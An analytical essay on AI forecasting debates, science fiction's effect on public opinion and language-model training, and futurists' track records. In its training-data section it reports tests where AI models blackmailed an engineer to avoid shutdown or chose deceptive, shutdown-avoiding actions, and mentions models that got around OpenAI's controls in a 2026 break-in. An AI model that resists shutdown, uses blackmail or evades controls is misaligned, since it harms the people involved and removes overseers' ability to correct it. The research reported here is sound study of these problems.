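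Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument also depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and further research could reveal this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet and no measurement could settle it now. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, like the asteroid. They add, as Gold did, that there is no base rate from which to estimate its probability, and they think governments should not base cost-benefit analysis on such estimates.

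The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. It also recalls early 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Its members accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of treating great uncertainty about a danger as if it guaranteed safety.

That overstates what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. The asteroid is still an awkward example for them, since astronomers responded to a 2% risk by studying it urgently. The two sides mainly disagree over what governments should do before the uncertainty is resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and, if AI turned out to be normal, worsen its ordinary harms, such as inequality. They prefer resilience,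 a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

### How this differs from thinking AI is weak

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called this "strange", since they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect its effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, so a single model's performance, good or bad, is not evidence for or against their view. Newport, by contrast, objects that AI companies do not know how to build what they promise.

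It also makes their view hard to refute, since almost any news about what AI can do is compatible with it. But in a footnote, they acknowledged that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. At the time, they thought AI researchers were nowhere near it. They also thought self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine.

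In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. By November 2026, such self-improvement had moved from a footnote to the top of their research agenda. They now say that they take the possibility seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly those abilities improve.

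The quadrant in their title comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles. Many AI executives score high only on the first, while people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules score high only on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously, and they use medicine to explain why. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic but ask how to make trials faster. This is sensible, but it weakens the prediction of slow change, because an obstacle that people can remove may not last for decades.

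They also see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if someone can easily check the result, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. Success is much harder to define in an open-ended task, such as choosing a research question and writing a worthwhile paper about it. Their project CRUX gave leading AI agents open-ended AI research to do, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

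The advances of 2026 in mathematics fit this account, because a computer can check a proof. But the CRUX results are early, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. Much AI research is also verifiable. If someone proposes a cheaper way to train a model, other researchers can train one that way and compare the cost and the scores. So the chasm may hold back AI research less than it holds back fields such as history or management.

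### How fast AI is spreading

More than a billion people now use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such counts because the counts don't measure how long people use AI or what for. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

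They especially criticise a popular chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. It compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are not much use until other people join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. The first two months showed how many curious people would try a free website, but two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work around ChatGPT.

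Surveys of professionals are also hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably differed in their questions and in the doctors who answered them, and neither is recent enough to describe medicine in late 2026.

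Within firms, programmers took up AI early. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that 62% of the programmers in one survey used AI for coding, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI already wrote 30% of the company's code. AI companies are lightly regulated, so they face few obstacles to using their latest models. Few other employers have staff as skilled with AI or work as easy to hand over to it.

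AI's effects are harder to find across the whole economy. The journalist Derek Thompson has pointed out that GDP growth in the United States has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. He concludes that the economy so far looks the way people would expect with a normal technology.

These figures are good evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy when Thompson wrote, but they are much less useful for predicting the 2030s. Growth and employment depend on many things besides AI. From the 2024 data on working hours, researchers estimated that AI might have added between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points to labour productivity. A gain near the bottom of that range would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

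Such figures are also a poor way to choose between the two camps, because both expect modest gains at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor do, and so does *AI 2027*, which predicts that economic change will be fairly gradual until AI can do virtually everything people can. National statistics would give little warning of a sudden break and would record it only after it had happened.

### Bold adopters and attackers

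The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong users. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but the boldest adopters determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay for the software and train its staff, while doctors typed their treatment plans into ChatGPT and asked it to check for mistakes. After an update in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its developer briefly took it down, and millions of people resumed using it afterward.

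AI agents could also remove some of the human bottlenecks that slowed earlier technologies. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the most from electric motors, whereas a firm might give an agent the same instructions and computer account as a new employee. If the agent could also redesign the firm's procedures and write the software to connect its systems, it would do much of the adaptation that used to take decades. Earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption, so their history would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

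This argument requires agents that firms can trust to work alone. Thompson, who admires the essay but doubts its conclusions about safety, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's view that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot fully do any job that existed in 2022. Agents have become much more capable, but doing a day's programming is still less than doing a whole job. Even a perfect agent could not sign a document that the law requires a doctor to sign. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help cut such red tape by influencing officials, a much more speculative claim than its point about doctors and ChatGPT.

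Rapid change may not depend on wide adoption. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter are the AI companies, the government and the military. If AI can automate AI research, an intelligence explosion could happen inside one company while most firms were still in the early stages of adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence concerns the rest of the economy, so it has little bearing on that possibility.

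Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI can also be dangerous without wide adoption, because an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of changing an organisation. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Tools that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone could download them. Yet they became important defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

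Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to repeat that success on purpose, by paying for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power grids and by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. They think restricting access to AI models would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Thompson, by contrast, thinks the dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little so far to build resilience. The defence they prefer may therefore not be ready when attackers get the tools.

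The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for another part of their argument. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that this gives people time to intervene. But OpenAI's models did their damage during a security test. Any agent able to reach the internet could be counted as already deployed, but then a company can deploy one by accident, and nobody gets time to intervene.

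### Agreement with the authors of *AI 2027*

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with eleven points of agreement.

The most important point of agreement concerns "strong AGI", which both camps define as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, because whenever AI takes over one task, progress will depend on another that it can't yet do. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

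The two groups disagree about whether strong AGI is coming. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for its arrival ranged from 2030 to 2035 at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a laboratory can produce strong AGI, because they believe it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, but expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year of the statement, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The prediction about science was too cautious if mathematics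 counts as science and the systems had little enough human help.

On policy, they agree that nobody has solved alignment even for current systems, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and they want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also say that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

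The two camps still differ over how much alignment matters. *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor had written two months earlier that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The models that got around OpenAI's controls in July 2026 were far from superhuman in most respects, which suggests that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

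The statement also comes close to giving the slow view a resolution criterion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI by about 2035. People could still disagree about whether that had happened, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, and do not think testing the system alone could establish it.

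## Whether science fiction shapes what people expect of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people think of AI as a separate species. If people do, films are an obvious possible cause, because they have shown AI that way at least since 1968, when HAL 9000 turned on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Critics of AI forecasts often assume that science fiction has distorted those forecasts. Researchers have tested parts of this causal claim on the public and, more recently, on AI models, whose training data include a great deal of science fiction.

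### Treating a story as something that happened

The best-known account of the error of generalizing from fictional evidence comes from Yudkowsky, whose own forecasts critics often dismiss as science fiction. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, and he explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

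Science fiction can shape what people expect of AI even when they don't believe it. Yudkowsky points out that people who had seen *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But if someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", the same people may answer that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might mention the fall of an Italian city-state. They treat the film as an "illustrative historical case", but it isn't evidence as a real case would be, because a scriptwriter chose how it ended.

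Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence about the future. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vinge novel who had such links and didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the man wasn't real. The novel showed only what Vinge had decided to write, which might not have been his best guess about the future.

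Scriptwriters have reason to choose futures that suit a plot, which needs characters who want something, a struggle that either side might win, and a turn that the audience doesn't expect. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. Narayanan and Kapoor's future would also be hard to dramatize, since much of it consists of hospitals deciding whether to buy software.

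Fiction portrays AI in several roles besides the enemy. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with six critics and a writer from Japan's science fiction association to choose 115 AI systems from fiction. They scored each system on nine characteristics and used statistical methods to sort the systems into four types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. They chose the systems partly for variety, so the results show the range of fictional AI but not how often audiences encounter each type.

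Yudkowsky thinks it would not be enough for a forecaster to allow for the taste for battles, because a story has to follow one path. A novelist can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a plot needs ten developments, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a chance of about 11%. *AI 2027*, which tells its forecast as a dated scenario, has the same drawback, though it is accompanied by ranges of dates outside the story.

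Yudkowsky thinks science fiction does the most damage when people decide which possibilities to discuss, before they estimate any probabilities. As an example, he treats the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility out of 2^100. People would need about 98 bits of evidence, enough to narrow the field to four, before it made sense to ask whether that particular future was coming. People who start with the film don't have that evidence, and they end up discussing who would win the war instead of what other kinds of mind engineers might build.

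This is a sound point about reasoning, and it applies equally to sceptics who dismiss a forecast because it sounds like a film. Yudkowsky also made a less secure claim about psychology. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly affect people's probability estimates, and asked how much havoc a two-hour film must cause. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several famous results of this kind, so researchers have to measure whether films affect people's views of AI.

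### Experiments on the public

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction shapes opinions of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten people. In a Good Authority article about their 2018 paper, Young and Carpenter describe surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked all respondents which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that fictional robots would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

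Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made the keenest fans even more opposed. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

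Young and Carpenter conclude that public opposition probably comes from legitimate fears of the weapons, not from campaigners' language. Their experiment supports the claim about language, but it can't show where the fears came from. It compared people who had just thought about films with people who had not, and nearly everyone in both groups had presumably been watching films for years. The finding about fans is less reliable than the main result because it comes from a small part of the sample.

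Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of images in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements and some neither. Participants also saw either no images or a set showing virtual assistants such as Siri, real personal robots, or film villains, including a Terminator.

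The film villains had no detectable effect by themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the gloomy one. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who read no statement, who averaged 2.50. The pictures did seem to matter when paired with a statement. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains with the gloomy statement, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful one.

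The half-point gap is between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate an effect. The combination of text and image explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may have needed the text to know what to conclude from a picture. A still picture is also a poor substitute for a film, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of watching *The Terminator*.

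Many critics worry more that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI is already doing than that it frightens them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

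The headlines were news, so they probably had more authority than a film would. This is still the best evidence that a few lines of text can change how people feel about the distant future of AI. It also counts against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But people can become more afraid of an event without thinking it more likely, and a forecast concerns only its likelihood.

### What surveys of viewers can show

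Several American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI, gene editing and therapeutic cloning. Young and Carpenter found the opposite for autonomous weapons. Both results may be right, because someone can like AI and still not want it to choose targets. But they make it hard to argue that science fiction simply turns people against machines.

None of these surveys can show that the films caused the opinions. People who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction, and young men tend to like both. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but not for everything else that draws people to science fiction.

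A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 came closer to measuring expectations. It covered two technologies that do not exist, mind uploading and terraforming (altering another planet so that people can live there). Respondents said whether they supported developing each technology and how likely they thought people were to develop it. After adjustment for age, education, politics and several other factors, the amount of science fiction people watched did not directly predict how likely they thought either technology was. How absorbed they felt while watching predicted it only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 3, the most absorbed viewers rated mind uploading about 0.27 points likelier, and terraforming about 0.48 points likelier, than people who seldom watched or were not absorbed.

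If fiction caused that difference, it slightly raised people's expectations of speculative technology. People who already believed in mind uploading might instead have found films about it more absorbing. The question also gave no deadline, so someone who expected uploading in ten years and someone who expected it in a thousand could both have answered "very likely".

Scholars are often more confident than this evidence justifies. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who study AI or its future. They agreed that popular stories go to unhelpful extremes, in which AI either solves every problem or takes over, and that the media, science fiction writers and technology companies hype these stories to attract attention. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as gardening and care for the elderly. Chubb and colleagues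 conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public, but their interviews recorded only what academics believe about the public. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines distract people and didn't find that they do.

Experiments in cognitive and social psychology give better reason to suspect some effect. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on them to argue that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely, and therefore their forecasts. This is plausible, but the article applies general findings about stories to nanotechnology and biotechnology, and nobody seems to have tested the claim directly on AI since.

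### Researchers and founders

Fiction could influence AI forecasts without affecting the public, because most of the influential forecasts come from researchers, company founders and a few writers. Some of these people are also novelists, as Vinge was.

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked twenty AI researchers working in Britain what they read for pleasure. In *What AI researchers read*, they identify six areas in which literature plays a part: what researchers study, which careers they choose, what communities they form, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine future societies that use AI. The last is the closest to forecasting. The interviews were a pilot study, and twenty people are too few to show how common these influences are. People are also unreliable judges of what influenced them, and a researcher who loved Asimov as a teenager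 might have gone into AI anyway.

Founders and engineers have often publicly named science fiction as an influence. Osawa and colleagues recount that Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, credited *Snow Crash*, *Ready Player One* and *Sword Art Online*. The engineer Masahiko Inami, who developed a way to make objects look transparent with reflective material, said the optical camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell* had influenced his research. Brooks complains that people imagine the future as Hollywood does, but he co-founded a company named after Asimov's *I, Robot*.

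Fiction's influence varies across these examples. A company's name may be only a tribute, while Inami took an effect from a story and found a way to produce it. Neither case shows that fiction made anyone's predictions worse. An engineer who builds something from a novel makes the novel look more accurate, much as investors can help a company's promises come true.

A robot charter at Chiba University in Japan and a South Korean code of robot ethics also refer to science fiction, specifically Asimov's three laws. These tell a robot not to harm people, to obey orders unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. But Asimov used the laws to generate plots, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about situations that no one could predict from the laws alone. If the stories were treated as evidence, they would show that the laws are not enough.

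Researchers can look for science fiction's influence in patents, without relying on people's memories. Hugo Gernsback, an inventor who in 1926 founded the first magazine devoted to science fiction, argued that a story can work like a patent by describing an invention that a reader later builds. In 1952 he proposed letting writers get provisional patents on their ideas.

A story that came before an invention didn't necessarily inspire it. In an 1894 novel set in the year 2000, John Jacob Astor described a railway that moved its cars with magnets, and in 1905 Alfred Zehden received a patent for one. But many engineers of the time were experimenting with railways, electricity and magnetism, so Zehden may never have heard of the novel. Patents that cite a story or use a word coined by a novelist are better evidence. Some exist, but even a citation doesn't show whether the inventor got the idea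 from the story or a lawyer found the story later. Inventors don't have to disclose what inspired them, so many real cases probably go unrecorded.

### Stories in the training data

Fiction might affect AI in a way it could not affect earlier technologies, because language models learn from text that includes novels, film plots and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. If a model learns how to behave as an AI partly from that text, stories about treacherous machines could make it more likely to behave treacherously. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, proposed ways to test this and urged the leading AI companies to act quickly if the tests confirmed it.

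*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, which showed that fiction in the training data significantly affects how such a model generates characters. This matters because a chatbot's helpful assistant is also a kind of character, which developers train a model to play.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of Turner's idea. They trained four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two got the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the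 other got documents in which they behaved well.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
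|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What the models had learned about AI clearly affected their choices. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which made no difference outside the situations they described. Developers normally follow this first stage with further training to make a model helpful and safe. After that training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

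The experiment can't show how much of this was due to fiction. The text that Tice and colleagues removed included news and research as well as novels, and the documents they added ranged from textbook chapters to film plots. They also tested stories alone, by inserting kind, reliable AI characters into old novels, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked far less well than documents that directly described how an AI should act in a crisis. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the stories' text was scenery and plot, or that their small models could not apply the lesson of a gentle story to a dangerous situation. The documents that worked better also closely resembled the test.

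In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this happened because Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model faced an unfamiliar situation in which it could act by itself, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI behavior from its earlier training. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In one test, they found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

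To change these expectations, the researchers trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Misbehaviour fell, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. A larger mixture of positive stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

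This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also got a large improvement without stories, by training the model on chats in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. To show that science fiction was to blame, they would have had to remove it from the original training text and train the model again from scratch, which would be very expensive. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a broader category that would include factual warnings about AI as well as novels.

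The blackmail test reads like a thriller, with an affair, a threat and a deadline, so a model may be continuing a familiar plot. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes testing this by varying how dramatic the scenarios are and asking the model to predict realistically what the AI would do. If the model still predicted more misbehaviour in the more dramatic versions, the plot would be affecting answers that were not meant as fiction.

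The kind of character in a model's training stories may affect its behavior more than the number of villains. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, with no AI characters. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful person, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations when the user was rude and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in fewer than 1% of the rude conversations.

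The same researchers then gave different habits to different characters. When told not to do something, helpful characters began to talk about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The trained model picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. It also learned more from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less famous universities. Overall, the assistant took on more from characters who resembled it. If this also holds for fictional machines, the Terminator may be fairly harmless as training data, and HAL, who is courteous and helpful until he decides to kill the crew, would be a worse influence. Nobody has tested that comparison, and a few thousand stories at the end of training may have a different effect from the same stories scattered through billions of pages.

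Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Some practically dismiss it, while others want to take precautions that require little effort anyway. Readers told the AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027* might help cause what the story described. The project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later stages of training will increasingly determine how an AI behaves. It expected training in reasoning to grow from between 1% and 10% of the computing used to about half by 2026, but conceded that this training's share of computing may not match its share of influence on a model's values.

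Experiments since then only partly support this reply. Tice and colleagues found that later training weakened the effects of the early text but did not remove them, and in Anthropic's tests the improvements survived further training. But the evidence gives writers little reason to avoid writing about the dangers of AI, since adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

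Bostrom meant his argument about goals and means to apply to almost any capable machine. In these tests, the same kind of model resisted shutdown often or hardly ever, depending on which documents its developers had added to the training data. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because the models were small or the tests artificial, and he is concerned with machines capable enough to hide their goals. But anyone predicting how the next models will behave needs to know what their developers trained them on.

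### Testing the effect on forecasts

Stories can change how an AI model behaves in tests, and novels have influenced what some engineers chose to build. It is still an assumption that films have distorted people's forecasts of AI. The experiments on the public measured support, opposition or fear, but none collected predicted dates or probabilities. Attitudes can vary independently of forecasts, since two people who both expect human-level AI by 2035 may feel very differently about it.

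Researchers could test the effect of science fiction directly by randomly assigning people to watch a film about an AI revolt, an equally exciting film without AI, or a documentary that argues for the same claims as the first film. Everyone would then estimate the probability of specific events by specific dates. Some of the dates should be only a year or two away, so that researchers can check whether the film made forecasts less accurate as well as different. Participants should answer again a month later to see whether any effect lasts.

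The study would have to be fairly large. In Bingaman and colleagues' survey, the hopeful and gloomy statements moved opinion apart by 0.17 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size from a film, researchers would need about 540 people in each group. Recruiting that many AI researchers to watch *The Terminator* would be hard, although asking each of them for forecasts both before and after the film would reduce the number needed.

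Even this experiment would measure the effect of one more film on people who have already seen dozens. To look for any effect of a lifetime of stories, researchers could ask half of a group for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and the other half for the probability that it does so by taking over military robots and fighting a war against people. The war is one of the possible catastrophes, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. If the second group still gave the higher average, the details of a familiar plot would be making the forecast worse, whatever the true risk is.

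## How past predictions turned out

Some real codes of robot ethics cite Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, but he also made serious predictions. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, people would read documents on their telephone screens, and ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road. Enough time has passed to score forecasts like these, as well as those of some sceptics who expected much less. The scores depend heavily on who chose the predictions, who marked them and how the markers treated vague ones.

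### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reported how well the science fiction writers Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had predicted the future. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of AI, and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reply was that past thinkers had been bad at this sort of forecast, so he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to check. He chose the three writers because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because their predictions had been right.

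Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and excluded their fiction. Its staff searched the files for predictions, worked with contractors to mark them, and offered readers $5 for each entry they could correct. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky kept the predictions with time spans of at least 30 years. He left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages. The last column below counts them all as failures.

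| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The markers also guessed how hard each prediction had been, on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Among those they rated 4 or 5, again leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Many of Heinlein's successes were predictions that something impossible, such as time travel, would stay impossible. He also made contradictory predictions about the common cold, that people would still be looking for a cure and that they would have conquered it, so one of them had to be right.

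Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" but admits that he has no benchmark for judging it. He argues that the three writers were guessing casually, whereas people who forecast transformative AI have spent thousands of hours on it and state their probabilities. He therefore expects the AI forecasts to be better, but thinks they would be worth taking seriously even if their record were like Heinlein's.

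He is right that predictions with a poor record can still deserve attention. One in 17 is about 6%, and a 6% chance of something that would transform the world is worth preparing for. But the success rate of a mixed list isn't the probability that any particular item on it will come true. Asimov's telephone screen and a superintelligence were both hard to foresee in 1964, but they have little else in common.

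It is also unclear how much the extra effort helps. *The Year 2000*, a famous book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, did about as well as Asimov's casual remarks. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who researched such records for Open Philanthropy, thought Kahn and Wiener had written as if they were 90% to 95% sure, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky answers that people can be far too confident and still make interesting predictions that often come true. That is a fair defence of Kahn and Wiener, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an estimate like Hubinger's 10% is right. Arb did not try to record how confident its three writers had been.

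### A stricter scorer

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which also avoided choosing people for their success. He graded the predictions himself, reading each one as written and counting near misses as wrong. He dropped statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could make them false.

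By that standard, Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future for business readers, was right 10% of the time, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The figure for Kaku covers only part of one book. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, who wrote the bestsellers *Megatrends* and *Future Shock*, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score.

Luu blames a few habits for these results. The futurists applied one big idea, usually exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they seldom reviewed their mistakes. Dixon, for example, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that by 2005 homes would have a great many of them. He was roughly right about the price, but households had no use for the extra lines.

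For contrast, Luu looked at people whose predictions had held up. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw that the web browser could become more important than the operating system. Luu thinks they did well because they knew their subject in depth. But he chose them from memory because they had done well, as he acknowledges, so the comparison can't show how often people with deep knowledge predict wrongly. He also mentions Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft executive, who had equally good information but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

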